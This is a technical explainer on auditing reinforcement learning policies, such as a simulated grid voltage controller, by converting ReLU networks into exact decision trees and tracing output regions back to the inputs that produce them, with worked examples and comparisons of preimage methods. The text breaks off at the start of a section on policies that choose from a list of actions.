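# Auditing a reinforcement learning policy with decision trees: tracing its outputs back to the inputs that produce them

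## Policies, decision trees and the argument for the audit

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts on an environment such as a game, a building or a power grid. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Training produces a policy, the function that maps the agent's observations to its actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights how it will behave. This is a serious obstacle to using a policy to run equipment that people depend on. One proposed remedy is to rewrite the policy as a decision tree, a nested series of if-then-else tests. An engineer can then pick a worrying range of outputs and look up the conditions under which the policy produces them.

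### A controller for grid voltages

Voltage control on a power grid makes a convenient example, because engineers already have firm views about what a good controller does. Logemann and Veith, in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, trained a simple agent on a simulated medium-voltage grid with solar installations and loads that vary over time. Without the agent, voltages left their permitted band for part of the run and the simulation switched the affected bus off. (A bus is a point of the grid where lines, loads and generators meet.)

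At each moment the agent receives an observation of ten numbers, the voltages at buses 2 to 11. The observation leaves out much of the grid's full state, such as the weather and the loads. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses "observation" for this kind of partial information. Engineers express the voltages per unit (p.u.), as fractions of the nominal voltage, so 1.05 p.u. is five percent above nominal.

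The policy outputs two setpoints, which are target values sent to a device, in this case the inverter of a solar installation. The inverter is at bus 5 according to the paper's text, but one of the paper's plots shows bus 4. One setpoint is for active power, which does useful work. The other is for reactive power, which does no net work but raises the local voltage when the inverter injects it and lowers the voltage when the inverter absorbs it. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024), a survey, describes reactive power control as a common way to manage bus voltage and gives 0.9 to 1.1 p.u. as an example of a desired range.

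The network's raw output is not yet a setpoint. Logemann and Veith pass each raw output *o* through the function

y = min(max(s · tanh(o) + b, y_min), y_max),

which squashes it, scales it by *s*, shifts it by *b* and clips it to the limits of the inverter. A last step adjusts the two values to what the inverter can deliver at that moment. An auditor with a question about megavars (MVar, the unit of reactive power) therefore has to settle which of these stages the question is about. Once the inverter acts on a setpoint, the voltages shift, and the shifted voltages make up the next observation. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop.

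The agent's task here is to keep the voltages as close as possible to 1 p.u. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all later rewards, weighted by a discount factor between 0 and 1 so that distant rewards count for less. Eric Veith, who leads the Oldenburg research group behind this work, says of such agents in *Putting smart agents through their paces* (2025), an article in the university's magazine Einblicke, that "we just have to tell it what the desired state is". This makes the method attractive, but it also means that somebody has to audit the result, because nobody has written a specification of the strategy and, according to the article, agents sometimes learn things in training that make little sense.

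### What a decision tree is

A decision tree starts with a single test at its root. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, an end point that holds an action. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines a decision tree for policies as a finite binary tree in which every inner node is a comparison between one variable and a constant, and every leaf has a label. The results of the comparisons determine which leaf a state reaches.

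Take an invented tree for the reactive power setpoint, with two tests and three leaves.

| Leaf | Conditions | Reactive power setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | bus 5 at or below 0.98 p.u. | inject 0.6 MVar |
| B | bus 5 above 0.98 p.u. and bus 11 at or below 1.05 p.u. | 0 MVar |
| C | bus 5 above 0.98 p.u. and bus 11 above 1.05 p.u. | inject 0.6 MVar |

Each row describes an input region, a set of observations that meet certain conditions. The regions do not overlap, and together they cover every possible observation. No test uses the other eight voltages, so their values do not affect the setpoint.

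Both tests in this tree look at one variable at a time. Plotted with bus 5 along one axis and bus 11 along the other, they cut the plane parallel to the axes and leave rectangles, and for that reason they go by the name of axis-parallel splits. An oblique split tests a weighted sum of several variables instead; Orfanos (2023), in *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks*, defines oblique trees by these linear combinations. An example would be

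0.6 × (voltage at bus 5) + 0.4 × (voltage at bus 11) ≤ 1.00.

In this test, the limit for bus 11 depends on the voltage at bus 5. With bus 5 at 0.97 p.u., the condition holds as long as bus 11 is at or below 1.045 p.u.; with bus 5 at 1.03 p.u., the limit for bus 11 drops to 0.955 p.u. The boundary is a slanted line in the plane of the two voltages, so a reader needs both to tell which side an observation falls on.

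A leaf can also hold a formula instead of a fixed action, and engineers have long used controllers equivalent to such trees. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) compares its agent with a conventional droop controller, which sets reactive power as a piecewise-linear function of local voltage. Written as a tree, the controller splits only on voltage and has five leaves: full injection below 0.90 p.u., injection that shrinks as voltage rises to 0.98, none in the deadband from 0.98 to 1.02, absorption that grows up to 1.10, and full absorption above that.

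An exact tree is built from the policy's parameters or full state table and gives the same output as the policy for every input it covers. A fitted tree is trained on sampled pairs of observations and actions and only approximates the policy. Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning lists 17 works that train a tree to imitate an opaque policy, more than for any other form of imitation, and another 10 that learn the policy as a tree from the start.

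### Asking forward and asking backward

The natural question to put to a policy is a forward one: given these voltages, what does it do? Anyone who has the network can answer by running it. The backward question starts from the other end. An auditor names an output region, meaning a set of actions or setpoints, and asks which observations lead there. Mathematicians call the answer the preimage. For a policy π and an output region *Y* it is the set of all observations *o* for which π(*o*) lies in *Y*. (Logemann and Veith use "output region" differently, for a part of the input space in which one linear formula gives the network's output.)

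Suppose an engineer uses the invented tree to find out when the controller injects more than 0.5 MVar. It does so in leaves A and C. Leaf A is unremarkable, since a droop controller also injects reactive power at a bus with low voltage. Leaf C is alarming because the voltage at bus 11 is already more than five percent too high, and the controller pushes it higher. The engineer can see this without knowing any machine learning, because the answer is in voltages and megavars.

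The same engineer could not audit the network itself by reading its weights. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* has two hidden layers of 256 units each, with 65,536 weights between them, and no single weight corresponds to anything on the grid. Logemann and Veith write that the meaning of any particular set of nodes eludes a human. Running the network many times is a poor substitute. Ten voltages, each tried at 0.01 p.u. intervals between 0.9 and 1.1, make about 17 trillion combinations, and testing them all would still leave the values in between unchecked. Simulated operation covers even less, because it tests only the situations that the simulation happens to produce. On its research page, *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, Veith's group at the University of Oldenburg gives this as its main reason for wanting equivalent representations of policy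 networks. The group argues that an agent may do well in tests because its strategy is sensible or because it was lucky and the simulated situations were easy to exploit, and that simulation alone cannot show which.

Researchers have also worked on backward questions outside power grids. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that lets a robot answer both general and targeted queries about its policy, partly so that non-experts could diagnose faults. *Why? Why not? When?* (2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a visual tool that lets people ask an agent those three questions, of which "when?" is the backward one. Both projects aimed to help people understand an agent, but an audit has to do more because its purpose is to rule something out.

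### The claim and its premises

Torben Logemann put the idea in those stronger terms in his master's thesis at the University of Oldenburg, *Explainability of power grid attack strategies learned by Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023). The thesis presents an algorithm that converts a whole policy network into a compressed decision tree. For a small policy, he reports, the compression makes it possible "to exactly track the action regions to their observation regions", that is, to trace outputs back to the inputs that produce them. He applied the algorithm to an agent that had learned to attack a power grid, aiming to show that an auditor can "ensure" that a feed-forward policy network, in which signals pass from input to output without loops, "has not learned unknown unknown strategies".

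In an audit, an unknown unknown is a failure that the auditor neither knows of nor knows to look for. When Logemann and Veith write that agents learn to counter unknown unknowns, they mean instead unexpected events in the agent's environment. The thesis is concerned with things the agent might do that its operators don't expect, and "ensure" is a strong verb to use about those. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) makes a much weaker claim about its own tree for a grid controller. It describes the tree as easy to audit and suitable for decision support, but recommends treating it as a candidate for further safeguards and not as a safety-certified system.

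For Logemann's conclusion to follow, four things have to be true.

1. The tree computes what the policy computes.
2. The tree's regions cover every input the policy can meet.
3. An expert can read the region behind a given output.
4. The expert can recognise harm from the region and the output alone.

Therefore no harmful behaviour stays hidden.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts its conclusion has to doubt a premise. Suppose the policy would do something harmful in a situation it can encounter. The observation in that situation falls into one of the tree's regions, because the regions cover everything the policy can encounter. The output at that region's leaf is the policy's real output, because the tree and the policy compute the same function. An expert who reads the leaf understands the conditions and the output, and recognises the harm.

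Each premise of the argument has some support. Exact conversion methods exist, and *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) offers proofs of equivalence for several kinds of network. Logemann and Veith report that their trees divide the whole input space into regions that do not overlap. The analyst can also set limits on each input so that the tree omits regions no real observation could reach, though coverage then depends on how accurate those limits are.

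The depth of a tree is a natural measure of its readability, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) caps it to limit the longest path an auditor must trace. However, Ringer and Tokic (2026) note in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that the rules people extract from policies often remain too complex to understand. To recognise harm, an expert can use a standard independent of the policy, such as the droop curve, which specifies what an inverter should do at a given voltage. Veith relies on the same kind of judgement when he says in Einblicke that his team can see which sensor thresholds lead to a decision, and so determine whether it makes sense or whether a statistical anomaly misled the agent in training.

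The premises require different kinds of evidence. A proof or a solver can establish that a tree matches a network and that its regions leave no gaps, but showing that a person can read a region and spot the harm in it requires evidence about people. In the last premise, "alone" means that the expert judges each region together with its output, without running the policy in its closed loop to see where a sequence of actions leads.

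To rule out failures that nobody thought of, the auditor also has to ask which inputs produce each output the policy can give, including the ordinary ones. This amounts to reading every leaf. Leaf B of the invented tree, for example, sets reactive power to zero whenever bus 5 is above 0.98 p.u. and bus 11 is at or below 1.05 p.u. Under this rule, the controller does nothing even if bus 11 has dropped to 0.85 p.u. and needs support. An auditor who asks only about large injections will never examine leaf B, because a setpoint of zero does not look worrying.

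## How an output region is traced back to an input region

The invented voltage controller has three leaves, so an engineer can read from a table when it injects more than 0.5 MVar. A tree for a real policy may have many more leaves, tests that mix several variables, and a formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action, so the engineer needs a procedure to find the answer. An exact procedure exists for trees with linear tests and linear formulas.

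The answer depends on which inputs the auditor admits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, therefore restrict the preimage to a set *C* of admitted inputs. For a policy *f* and an output region *Y*, it becomes

f_C⁻¹(Y) = {x ∈ C : f(x) ∈ Y}.

*C* is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. *Y* can be a range of setpoints, but the definition also works for a policy that chooses from a list of actions. Such a policy typically scores each action and takes the one with the highest score, so "the policy chooses action 1" means that action 1 scores at least as high as every other action. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a controller decides to drive left, and the preimage of that decision is the set of car positions that lead to it.

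### Collecting the leaves

If every leaf holds a fixed action, the auditor keeps the leaves whose action lies in *Y*. For each of these leaves, the auditor follows the path back to the root and records each test and its result. These conditions describe the leaf's input region. The preimage is the part of the union of these regions that lies in *C*.

A leaf with a formula takes more work, because its output may lie in *Y* for some of its inputs and outside *Y* for others. Suppose the conditions on the path to leaf *i* are the inequalities A_i x ≤ b_i, the leaf's formula is w_i · x + c_i, and the auditor asks for outputs of at least *t*. The leaf then contributes

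{x ∈ C : A_i x ≤ b_i and w_i · x + c_i ≥ t}.

The output condition is one more linear inequality on the inputs, so it is added to those from the path. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, is then used to check whether any input satisfies them all. Logemann and Veith give the solver a dummy objective, minimising the constant 0, so that the result depends only on whether a solution exists. If none exists, the leaf adds nothing to the input region.

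The same test can also determine whether a region contains a particular observation or overlaps another region, so an auditor can add conditions to the question, such as that bus 11 is above 1.05 p.u. A policy with two outputs has two formulas in each leaf, and the auditor can set conditions on both, such as high active power together with low reactive power. If the output region is in two pieces, such as "below 0.2 or above 0.8", the auditor traces each piece separately and takes the union of the results.

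Linear programming allows "at most" constraints but not "less than" constraints, so Logemann and Veith relax the strict inequalities and note that the case of equality needs a separate check. This check can matter when the leaves hold fixed actions. For example, leaf C of the invented tree applies when the voltage at bus 11 is above 1.05 p.u. Relaxing that test would wrongly include a voltage of exactly 1.05 p.u., at which the controller injects nothing.

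### A worked example

Suppose a policy has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and let d = x1 − x2. The policy's decision tree has three leaves, and the auditor wants to know which inputs produce outputs of at least 0.8.

| Leaf | Conditions | Output | Part with output of at least 0.8 | Share of the input square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d at most 0 | 0 | none | 0% |
| 2 | d above 0 and at most 0.5 | 2d | d from 0.4 to 0.5 | 5.5% |
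| 3 | d above 0.5 | 2 − 2d | d above 0.5 and at most 0.6 | 4.5% |

In leaf 1 the added condition is 0 ≥ 0.8, which no input satisfies. In leaf 2 it is 2d ≥ 0.8, so d must be at least 0.4. In leaf 3 it is 2 − 2d ≥ 0.8, so d can be at most 0.6. The union is the slanted band 0.4 ≤ d ≤ 0.6 across the square. The part of the square where d is at least *t* is a triangle of area (1 − t)²/2, so the band has an area of (0.6² − 0.4²)/2 = 0.1, or 10% of the square.

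The two leaves have different formulas but contribute to a single connected band, so an auditor who stopped after leaf 2 would wrongly think the high outputs ended at d = 0.5. No leaf has a solution for outputs of at least 1.2, which proves that the policy never produces such an output in the square.

The threshold 1 is a borderline case because the output reaches 1 only where d is exactly 0.5. These points form a line with no area, so random sampling would almost certainly miss them. Logemann and Veith use another linear program to recognise such cases. It adds the same amount of slack to every inequality and maximises that amount. If the maximum is positive, the region has an interior. If it is zero, the region is as thin as this line, and if it is negative, the region is empty.

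### From a setpoint back to the raw output

The grid controller squashes its raw output *o* with tanh, scales it by *s*, shifts it by *b* and clips it to get the setpoint *y*. Because tanh is curved, a condition on the setpoint is not a linear inequality on the inputs. But tanh only ever increases, so a threshold on the setpoint corresponds to exactly one threshold on the raw output. For a positive scale *s* and a threshold *t* that lies within the inverter's limits and within the reach of the scaled tanh,

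y ≥ t exactly when o ≥ artanh((t − b)/s),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With scale 1 and offset 0, a setpoint of at least 0.6 means a raw output of at least artanh(0.6) = ln 2, or about 0.693. The auditor puts 0.693 into the linear program and proceeds as before. If the formulas in the worked example gave the raw output, setpoints of at least 0.6 would come from the band where d lies between 0.347 and 0.653, about 15% of the square.

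Clipping maps many raw outputs to the same setpoint. If the inverter's upper limit is 0.6, every raw output of 0.693 or more produces a setpoint of exactly 0.6, so the preimage of 0.6 is the whole 15% band. Without the clip, it would be just the two lines at the band's edges. To trace a range that ends at the limit, such as 0.5 to 0.6, an auditor therefore has to keep the lower condition, a raw output of at least 0.549, and drop the upper one. Setpoints above 0.6 have an empty preimage, but only under the present limit. If an operator raised the limit to 0.8, the same policy would send setpoints of up to 0.76, the value of tanh(1), and an audit of the clipped setpoints would not have shown this.

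The last step, in which the controller adjusts both setpoints to what the inverter can deliver at that moment, is harder to invert because the policy observes only ten voltages, not the available power. An auditor can trace the policy's requested setpoint, but tracing the delivered power would require adding the available power as a variable.

### Boxes and neighbours in many dimensions

An auditor can plot the band when there are two inputs, but nobody can picture the region enclosed by a dozen conditions on a path when the inputs are ten voltages and each condition may involve a weighted sum of all ten. Logemann and Veith offer two aids.

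One is the largest axis-parallel box that fits inside a leaf's region. A box gives each variable its own interval, independent of the others, which makes it much easier to read. To find it, Logemann and Veith take the box's lower corner *x* and its side lengths *y* as unknowns and solve

maximise Σ ln y_j subject to A x + A⁺ y ≤ b,

where A⁺ is the matrix A with its negative entries set to zero. The sum of logarithms is largest when the volume is largest. The constraint tests each inequality at the corner of the box where it is hardest to satisfy, so if that corner passes, the whole box does.

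Logemann and Veith's example is a region where x − 3y and 2x + y both lie between −10 and 10. The largest box inside it runs from −4 to 4 in x and from −2 to 2 in y, and has an area of 32. They give the region's area as 53.88 and conclude that the box covers 59.4% of it. But the stated inequalities enclose a parallelogram with an area of 400/7, about 57.1, so the box covers 56%. The error does not affect the method, and with either area the box leaves out more than 40% of the region.

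An auditor who treats the box as the whole region will miss some of the inputs to which the leaf's formula applies. In the illustration, the highest values of x and y are 4 and 2 in the box, but about 5.7 and 4.3 in the region. A box covers much less of a thin, slanted region. The largest boxes that fit into the two parts of the band from the worked example are squares with sides of 0.05, and together they cover 5% of the band. One such box has x1 between 0.70 and 0.75 and x2 between 0.25 and 0.30. An auditor who saw only this box would not learn that the policy gives an output of 0.9 when x1 is 0.45 and x2 is 0.

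An inner box never causes a false alarm, since every input in it belongs to the region. But it leaves out some of the region's inputs, which is the worse error in an audit meant to rule something out. Logemann and Veith also record each region's bounding box, the smallest box that contains the whole region. The bounding box of the band runs from 0.4 to 1 in x1 and from 0 to 0.6 in x2. It includes every input in the band but is 3.6 times as large, so most of the inputs in it are harmless. It is safest to use either box only to choose which regions to examine, and to use the full inequalities to determine which inputs belong to them. Logemann and Veith note that the inner boxes are much smaller than the regions. They consider adding boxes to cover the rest of each region, which would complicate the overview, and leave open how useful the boxes will be in practice.

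Logemann and Veith also draw a neighbourhood graph. Each point represents a region, with larger points for regions of larger volume, and a line connects two points if their regions touch. Because a controlled system often changes little from one step to the next, the next observation often falls in the same region or an adjacent one. The lines therefore show which changes of formula the policy is likely to go through. Logemann and Veith demonstrate this on Mountain Car, a standard test problem whose two inputs are the position and velocity of a car that has to get up a hill. They overlay a run of the policy on the graph and can follow the car from region to region, across one where the force changes steeply, until it reaches the top.

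Line thickness is meant to reveal abrupt changes. Logemann and Veith treat the coefficients of each region's formula, including the constant, as a vector, and set the thickness to 1 − |cos α|, where α is the angle between the two regions' vectors. In a tree made from a neural network like theirs, the strength and direction of the policy's response to its inputs change at a border, but the output itself doesn't jump, because the network is a continuous function.

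Line thickness can miss large changes in how the policy responds on either side of a border. In the worked example, the output rises with d in leaf 2 and falls equally fast in leaf 3. The vectors are (2, −2, 0) and (−2, 2, 2), but the thickness is only 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 because taking the absolute value treats opposite directions as alike. The angle between two vectors also ignores their lengths. If one region had the formula 0.1d and its neighbour 10d, the policy would respond a hundred times as strongly on one side of the border, yet the line would have no thickness. The angle is undefined for leaf 1, whose coefficients are all zero. A thick line is a good reason to examine a border, but large changes can also occur where the line is thin. The length of the difference between the two vectors would be a useful second measure, as it is large for both the reversal and the hundredfold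 change in strength.

### Other questions people ask of a policy

Tracing is easy to confuse with several better-known techniques for explaining or checking neural networks. One of these, the saliency map, shows how strongly each input influences the output at one observation. At x1 = 0.70 and x2 = 0.25 in the worked example, the output is 0.9, and a map based on slopes would give x1 and x2 equal weight with opposite signs. It would give the same weights everywhere in leaf 2, including where the output is only 0.1. The map correctly shows which inputs matter, but not the values at which the output becomes high.

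An explanation of a single case can include such values, for example by saying that the output was 0.9 because d was 0.45. This is true of that case but doesn't show whether the policy gives high outputs elsewhere, as it does in leaf 3. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, see preimages as a complement to existing explanation techniques because preimages identify whole regions of the input that matter to a decision.

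Formal verification also covers whole regions, but it starts from a property that somebody has already written down. According to Zhang and colleagues, a verifier returns yes or no depending on whether every input in a given set leads to an output in a given set. In the worked example, a verifier could prove that the output stays below 0.8 whenever x2 is at least 0.7. If the property were that the output always stays below 0.8, the verifier would return no, perhaps with one counterexample, such as x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.25. Tracing gives the complete band of such inputs, and the auditor doesn't have to guess beforehand which inputs might be involved. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) make the same case for preimages in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, arguing that the full extent of an unsafe region is more useful than isolated counterexamples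 for debugging and for planning a safe recovery.

The two tasks overlap when the preimage of a forbidden output is empty, which proves that the policy never produces that output. Auditors still have to specify the output, but tracing saves them from having to specify the input region.

### Computing preimages without a tree

Researchers in neural network verification compute preimages directly from the network, without a tree. They do this mostly for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is a linear function for any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, so an exact method can go through the patterns one by one and solve the same kind of linear problem as for a leaf.

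The number of patterns makes exact computation slow. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) reports that the time required is exponential in the number of neurons. Marzari and colleagues and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) both describe the exact problem as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Zhang and colleagues ran an exact method by Matoba and Fleuret on a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units that assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots. The method took about 53 minutes on average for each lot, and it could not handle controllers with 128 hidden units for simple reinforcement learning tasks.

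Most methods therefore compute an approximation, and an auditor has to know whether it is an inner or an outer set. An inner set contains only inputs that lead to the output region but may omit some, while an outer set contains all of them but may include others. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses this distinction for systems controlled by a neural network, and notes that an outer set supports only some claims. A collision cannot happen from a starting state outside an outer set for that collision, but a system that starts inside an outer set for a goal may still fail to reach the goal.

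*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, an algorithm that computes outer sets. INVPROP takes a condition on the output and bounds the inputs, whereas an ordinary verifier takes limits on the inputs and bounds the output. It picks a weighted sum of the inputs, computes a lower bound on that sum over the preimage, and discards every input for which the sum is smaller. Repeating this for several weighted sums encloses the preimage between flat boundaries. For the band in the worked example, boundaries parallel to the axes would give the bounding box, and adding two more at d = 0.4 and d = 0.6 would give the band itself.

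Flat walls alone always enclose a convex shape, one without dents or gaps, which can make the answer useless. In the worked example, outputs of at most 0.2 come from inputs where d is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. These two pieces cover 60% of the square and include all four corners, so the smallest convex shape around them is the entire square. Kotha and colleagues' method can avoid this problem by dividing the input space and bounding each part separately. On a benchmark where a simple moving object must avoid an obstacle, they report outer sets more than 2,500 times tighter than those from earlier work, computed in less than half the time.

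PREMAP, a method by Zhang and colleagues, can produce either an inner or an outer set. It bounds the network's output with one linear function from below and another from above. The inputs where the lower function meets the output condition form an inner set, because the network must meet the condition there too. The network must also fail the condition wherever the upper function does, so removing those inputs leaves an outer set. If the gap between the two sets is too wide, the algorithm splits the region and computes new bounds for each part.

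The worked example shows why splitting helps. As d goes from 0.3 to 0.7, the output rises from 0.6 to 1 and falls back to 0.6. No linear function that stays below the output on this range can reach 0.8, so the inner set for outputs of at least 0.8 is empty. The function 2d stays above the output and gives an outer set from 0.4 to 0.7. After a split at d = 0.5, where the formula changes, the bounds on each side can match the output exactly, and both sets become the true band from 0.4 to 0.6.

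On the parking network, PREMAP took about a second to find inner sets that covered 94.5% of the preimage on average. Larger controllers take longer. For Dubins Rejoin, an aircraft control task whose network has 512 hidden units, PREMAP needed nearly ten minutes and 677 separate regions to cover 75% of a preimage. Björklund and colleagues have since made the method at least ten times faster on control tasks. Every input in an inner set is guaranteed to belong to the preimage, but the coverage figures are estimates from random samples. They also measure volume, so the missing quarter could contain inputs the policy rarely receives or most of the inputs it does receive. Björklund and colleagues added an option to weight inputs by their likelihood, which helps if those likelihoods are known.

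Marzari and colleagues' method is faster but gives up certainty. It fits many small decision trees to samples of the network's behaviour, keeps the leaves in which every sample had the output in question, and tests each of these boxes again with fresh samples. If all n = ln δ / ln R fresh samples pass, then with confidence 1 − δ at least a fraction R of the box belongs to the preimage. For 99.9% confidence and a fraction of 99.5%, n is 1,379. On Dubins Rejoin, the method covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in about a minute, and 0.3% of the volume was wrong. On Lunar Lander, a landing task, the retest reduced the error from 3.5% to 0.3%. The method also has a theoretical guarantee on coverage, but it assumes that the preimage consists of boxes of some minimum size, so it doesn't apply to a slanted band, which no finite set of boxes fills exactly.

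*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026), the most recent of these methods, computes an inner and an outer set in the same run, so the auditor can see how much remains undecided. It works only for networks whose units apply a particular kind of polynomial, so the owner of an ordinary ReLU policy would have to train a new network or an imitation of the old one. Network size also remains a problem. In tests on image classifiers with 500 units per layer, the inner set covered 37% to 48% of the true preimage for one type of network and only 2% to 14% for another.

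| Method | What the auditor gets | Where it can be wrong | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing through an exact tree | the whole preimage, leaf by leaf | nowhere, if the tree is exact | those with a tree of manageable size |
| Exact enumeration | the whole preimage | nowhere | very small ReLU networks |
| Kotha and colleagues | an outer set | includes harmless inputs | ReLU networks |
| Zhang and colleagues | an inner or an outer set | leaves inputs out, or includes harmless ones | ReLU networks |
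| Marzari and colleagues | a short list of boxes | leaves inputs out and includes a few wrong ones | any network the auditor can run |
| Albool and Shoukry | an inner and an outer set | between the two sets | polynomial networks |

Tracing outputs with a tree can still be difficult for a large network, because building the tree can mean computing an enormous number of leaves. Once the tree exists, tracing an output region takes one small linear program per leaf. The auditor can trace any number of output regions with the same tree, and can read the leaves without having a particular output in mind.

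The direct methods need an output region to start from. An auditor without a tree could still divide the full range of setpoints into intervals and compute an outer set for each. Every admitted input would then fall into at least one set, but where sets overlapped, the auditor would not know which interval contained the policy's output.

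## Rewriting a neural policy as an exactly equivalent tree

The audit's first premise is that the tree computes the same function as the policy. Researchers have proved that every network of ReLU units has an exactly equivalent tree. An algorithm can build this tree from the network's weights without running the policy, but the tree's size is a problem.

### Why a ReLU network is already a tree

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs that sum. Otherwise, it is off and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear, because weighted sums of weighted sums simplify to a single weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant.

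Each test in the tree checks whether one unit of the network is on. A first-layer unit is on when a weighted sum of the inputs is above a limit, so its test is an oblique split. A second-layer unit takes the first layer's outputs, which are linear in the original inputs on any branch where the first layer's states are known. Its test is therefore also an oblique split on the original inputs, but the weights differ between branches. A tree with one level of tests per unit has a leaf for every pattern of on and off units, and each leaf holds that pattern's linear formula.

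Nguyen and colleagues published algorithms for converting ReLU classifiers into trees in 2020, and Aytekin set out this equivalence in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022). *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* argues that earlier work lacked either a practical implementation or full rigour, for example by omitting bias terms, and gives proofs that include them.

The core of the proof is an induction on the tests that any given input meets on its way down the tree. The first test agrees with the first unit because both check the same inequality. If all the tests so far agree with their units, the simplified sums for the next unit equal the sums that the network computes, so the next test agrees too. When the input reaches a leaf, its path therefore matches the network's activation pattern, and the leaf's formula gives the network's output.

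On a computer, the tree's and the network's outputs can differ slightly because they do the same arithmetic in a different order and round differently. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* reports agreement up to machine precision on its test data. Rounding can send an input that lies almost exactly on a border to the neighbouring leaf. This hardly changes a setpoint, since the network's output does not jump at a border. A policy that picks from a list of actions could pick a different one, but only where the two best scores are nearly tied.

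### The NN2EQCDT algorithm

A full tree for ten units has 1,024 leaves, and each additional unit doubles that number. NN2EQCDT, the algorithm from Logemann's thesis, keeps the tree smaller by checking each branch before adding it.

The algorithm works through the network layer by layer. For every open branch it stores an effective weight matrix Ŵ and an effective bias vector B̂, which express the sums in the current layer directly in terms of the original inputs. In the first layer these are simply the layer's own weights and biases. For each later layer *i*, the algorithm reads the states of the previous layer's units from the branch as a vector *a* of ones and zeros and computes

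Ŵ_i = (W_i ⊙ a) Ŵ_{i−1} and B̂_i = (W_i ⊙ a) B̂_{i−1} + B_i.

Here W_i and B_i are the layer's own weights and biases, and W_i ⊙ a is the weight matrix with zeros in place of all weights on signals from units that are off. Unit *k* of the layer then supplies the rule

Σ_j (Ŵ_i)_{kj} x_j + (B̂_i)_k > 0.

Before adding a node, the algorithm checks whether any input within the allowed limits can satisfy the node's rule and all the rules above it. If none can, the algorithm leaves out the node and everything below it. The original version made this check with an SMT solver, a general tool for deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together. Logemann and Veith later switched to linear programming, which is faster. After the last layer, the algorithm turns the final rules into output formulas and removes any test that has the same result for every input that reaches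 it.

The slanted band in the earlier tracing example comes from a network with two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5), output = 2h1 − 4h2.

Both units have effective weights (1, −1), and their biases are 0 and −0.5. With d = x1 − x2, the two rules are d > 0 and d > 0.5.

| h1 | h2 | Conditions | Output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | d at most 0 | 0 | leaf 1 |
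| on | off | d above 0 and at most 0.5 | 2d | leaf 2 |
| on | on | d above 0.5 | 2 − 2d | leaf 3 |
| off | on | d at most 0 and above 0.5 | 2 − 4d | impossible |

When both units are on, the output weights stay at 2 and −4, so the effective weights are 2 · (1, −1) − 4 · (1, −1) = (−2, 2) and the effective bias is 2 · 0 − 4 · (−0.5) = 2. This gives the formula 2 − 2d. When h1 is off, h2 cannot be on, so the algorithm discards the branch where it is. The h2 test then has only one possible result when h1 is off, so the algorithm removes that test too. The remaining tree has two tests and three leaves.

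If the network had 18 more units, the algorithm could skip 2^18, or 262,144, patterns by cutting this one branch early. Pruning also prevents a false alarm. The impossible leaf has the formula 2 − 4d, which is at least 2 whenever d is at most 0, so someone skimming the formulas of an unpruned tree would think the policy could output 2 or more, when its true maximum is 1.

Limits on the inputs make the tree even smaller. Suppose the engineer knows that x1 never exceeds 0.4 and that x2 is never negative. Then d is at most 0.4, h2 never switches on, and the algorithm removes leaf 3. The smaller tree is exact as long as the limits hold. If x1 reaches 0.9 while x2 is 0, the tree outputs 1.8 and the network outputs 0.2, and nothing in the tree shows that its output is wrong. A simulator can enforce such limits, but a real sensor can produce readings outside the expected range.

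For Mountain Car, Logemann and Veith use the simulator's limits, which are −1.2 to 0.6 for position and −0.07 to 0.07 for velocity. They plot the converted policy as a surface of flat pieces over these two inputs, with the force on the car as the height. Their graph of neighbouring regions has labels up to at least 40, which suggests dozens of regions, although the numbering may also count inner nodes of the tree. Logemann describes the compression of a small policy as drastic.

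The grid voltage controller's converted form is much simpler. It has just two regions, and almost all the simulated observations fall into one of them. In that region, each of the controller's two raw outputs is a weighted sum of ten voltages plus a constant, so 22 numbers fully describe the network's behavior there.

This simplicity depends partly on the input limits. Logemann and Veith say that restricting the input space to the box spanned by the simulated data produced an interpretable graph. The voltages they plot for the controlled grid all lie between 1.03 and 1.11 p.u. If the box came from data like these, the two regions cover normal operation, and a bus that dropped to 0.85 p.u. would fall outside the inputs the tree covers. An audit of rare events requires wider limits, because those events lie outside the box. The same algorithm can convert the policy again with wider limits,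 though this may produce many more regions.

### Policies that choose from a list of actions

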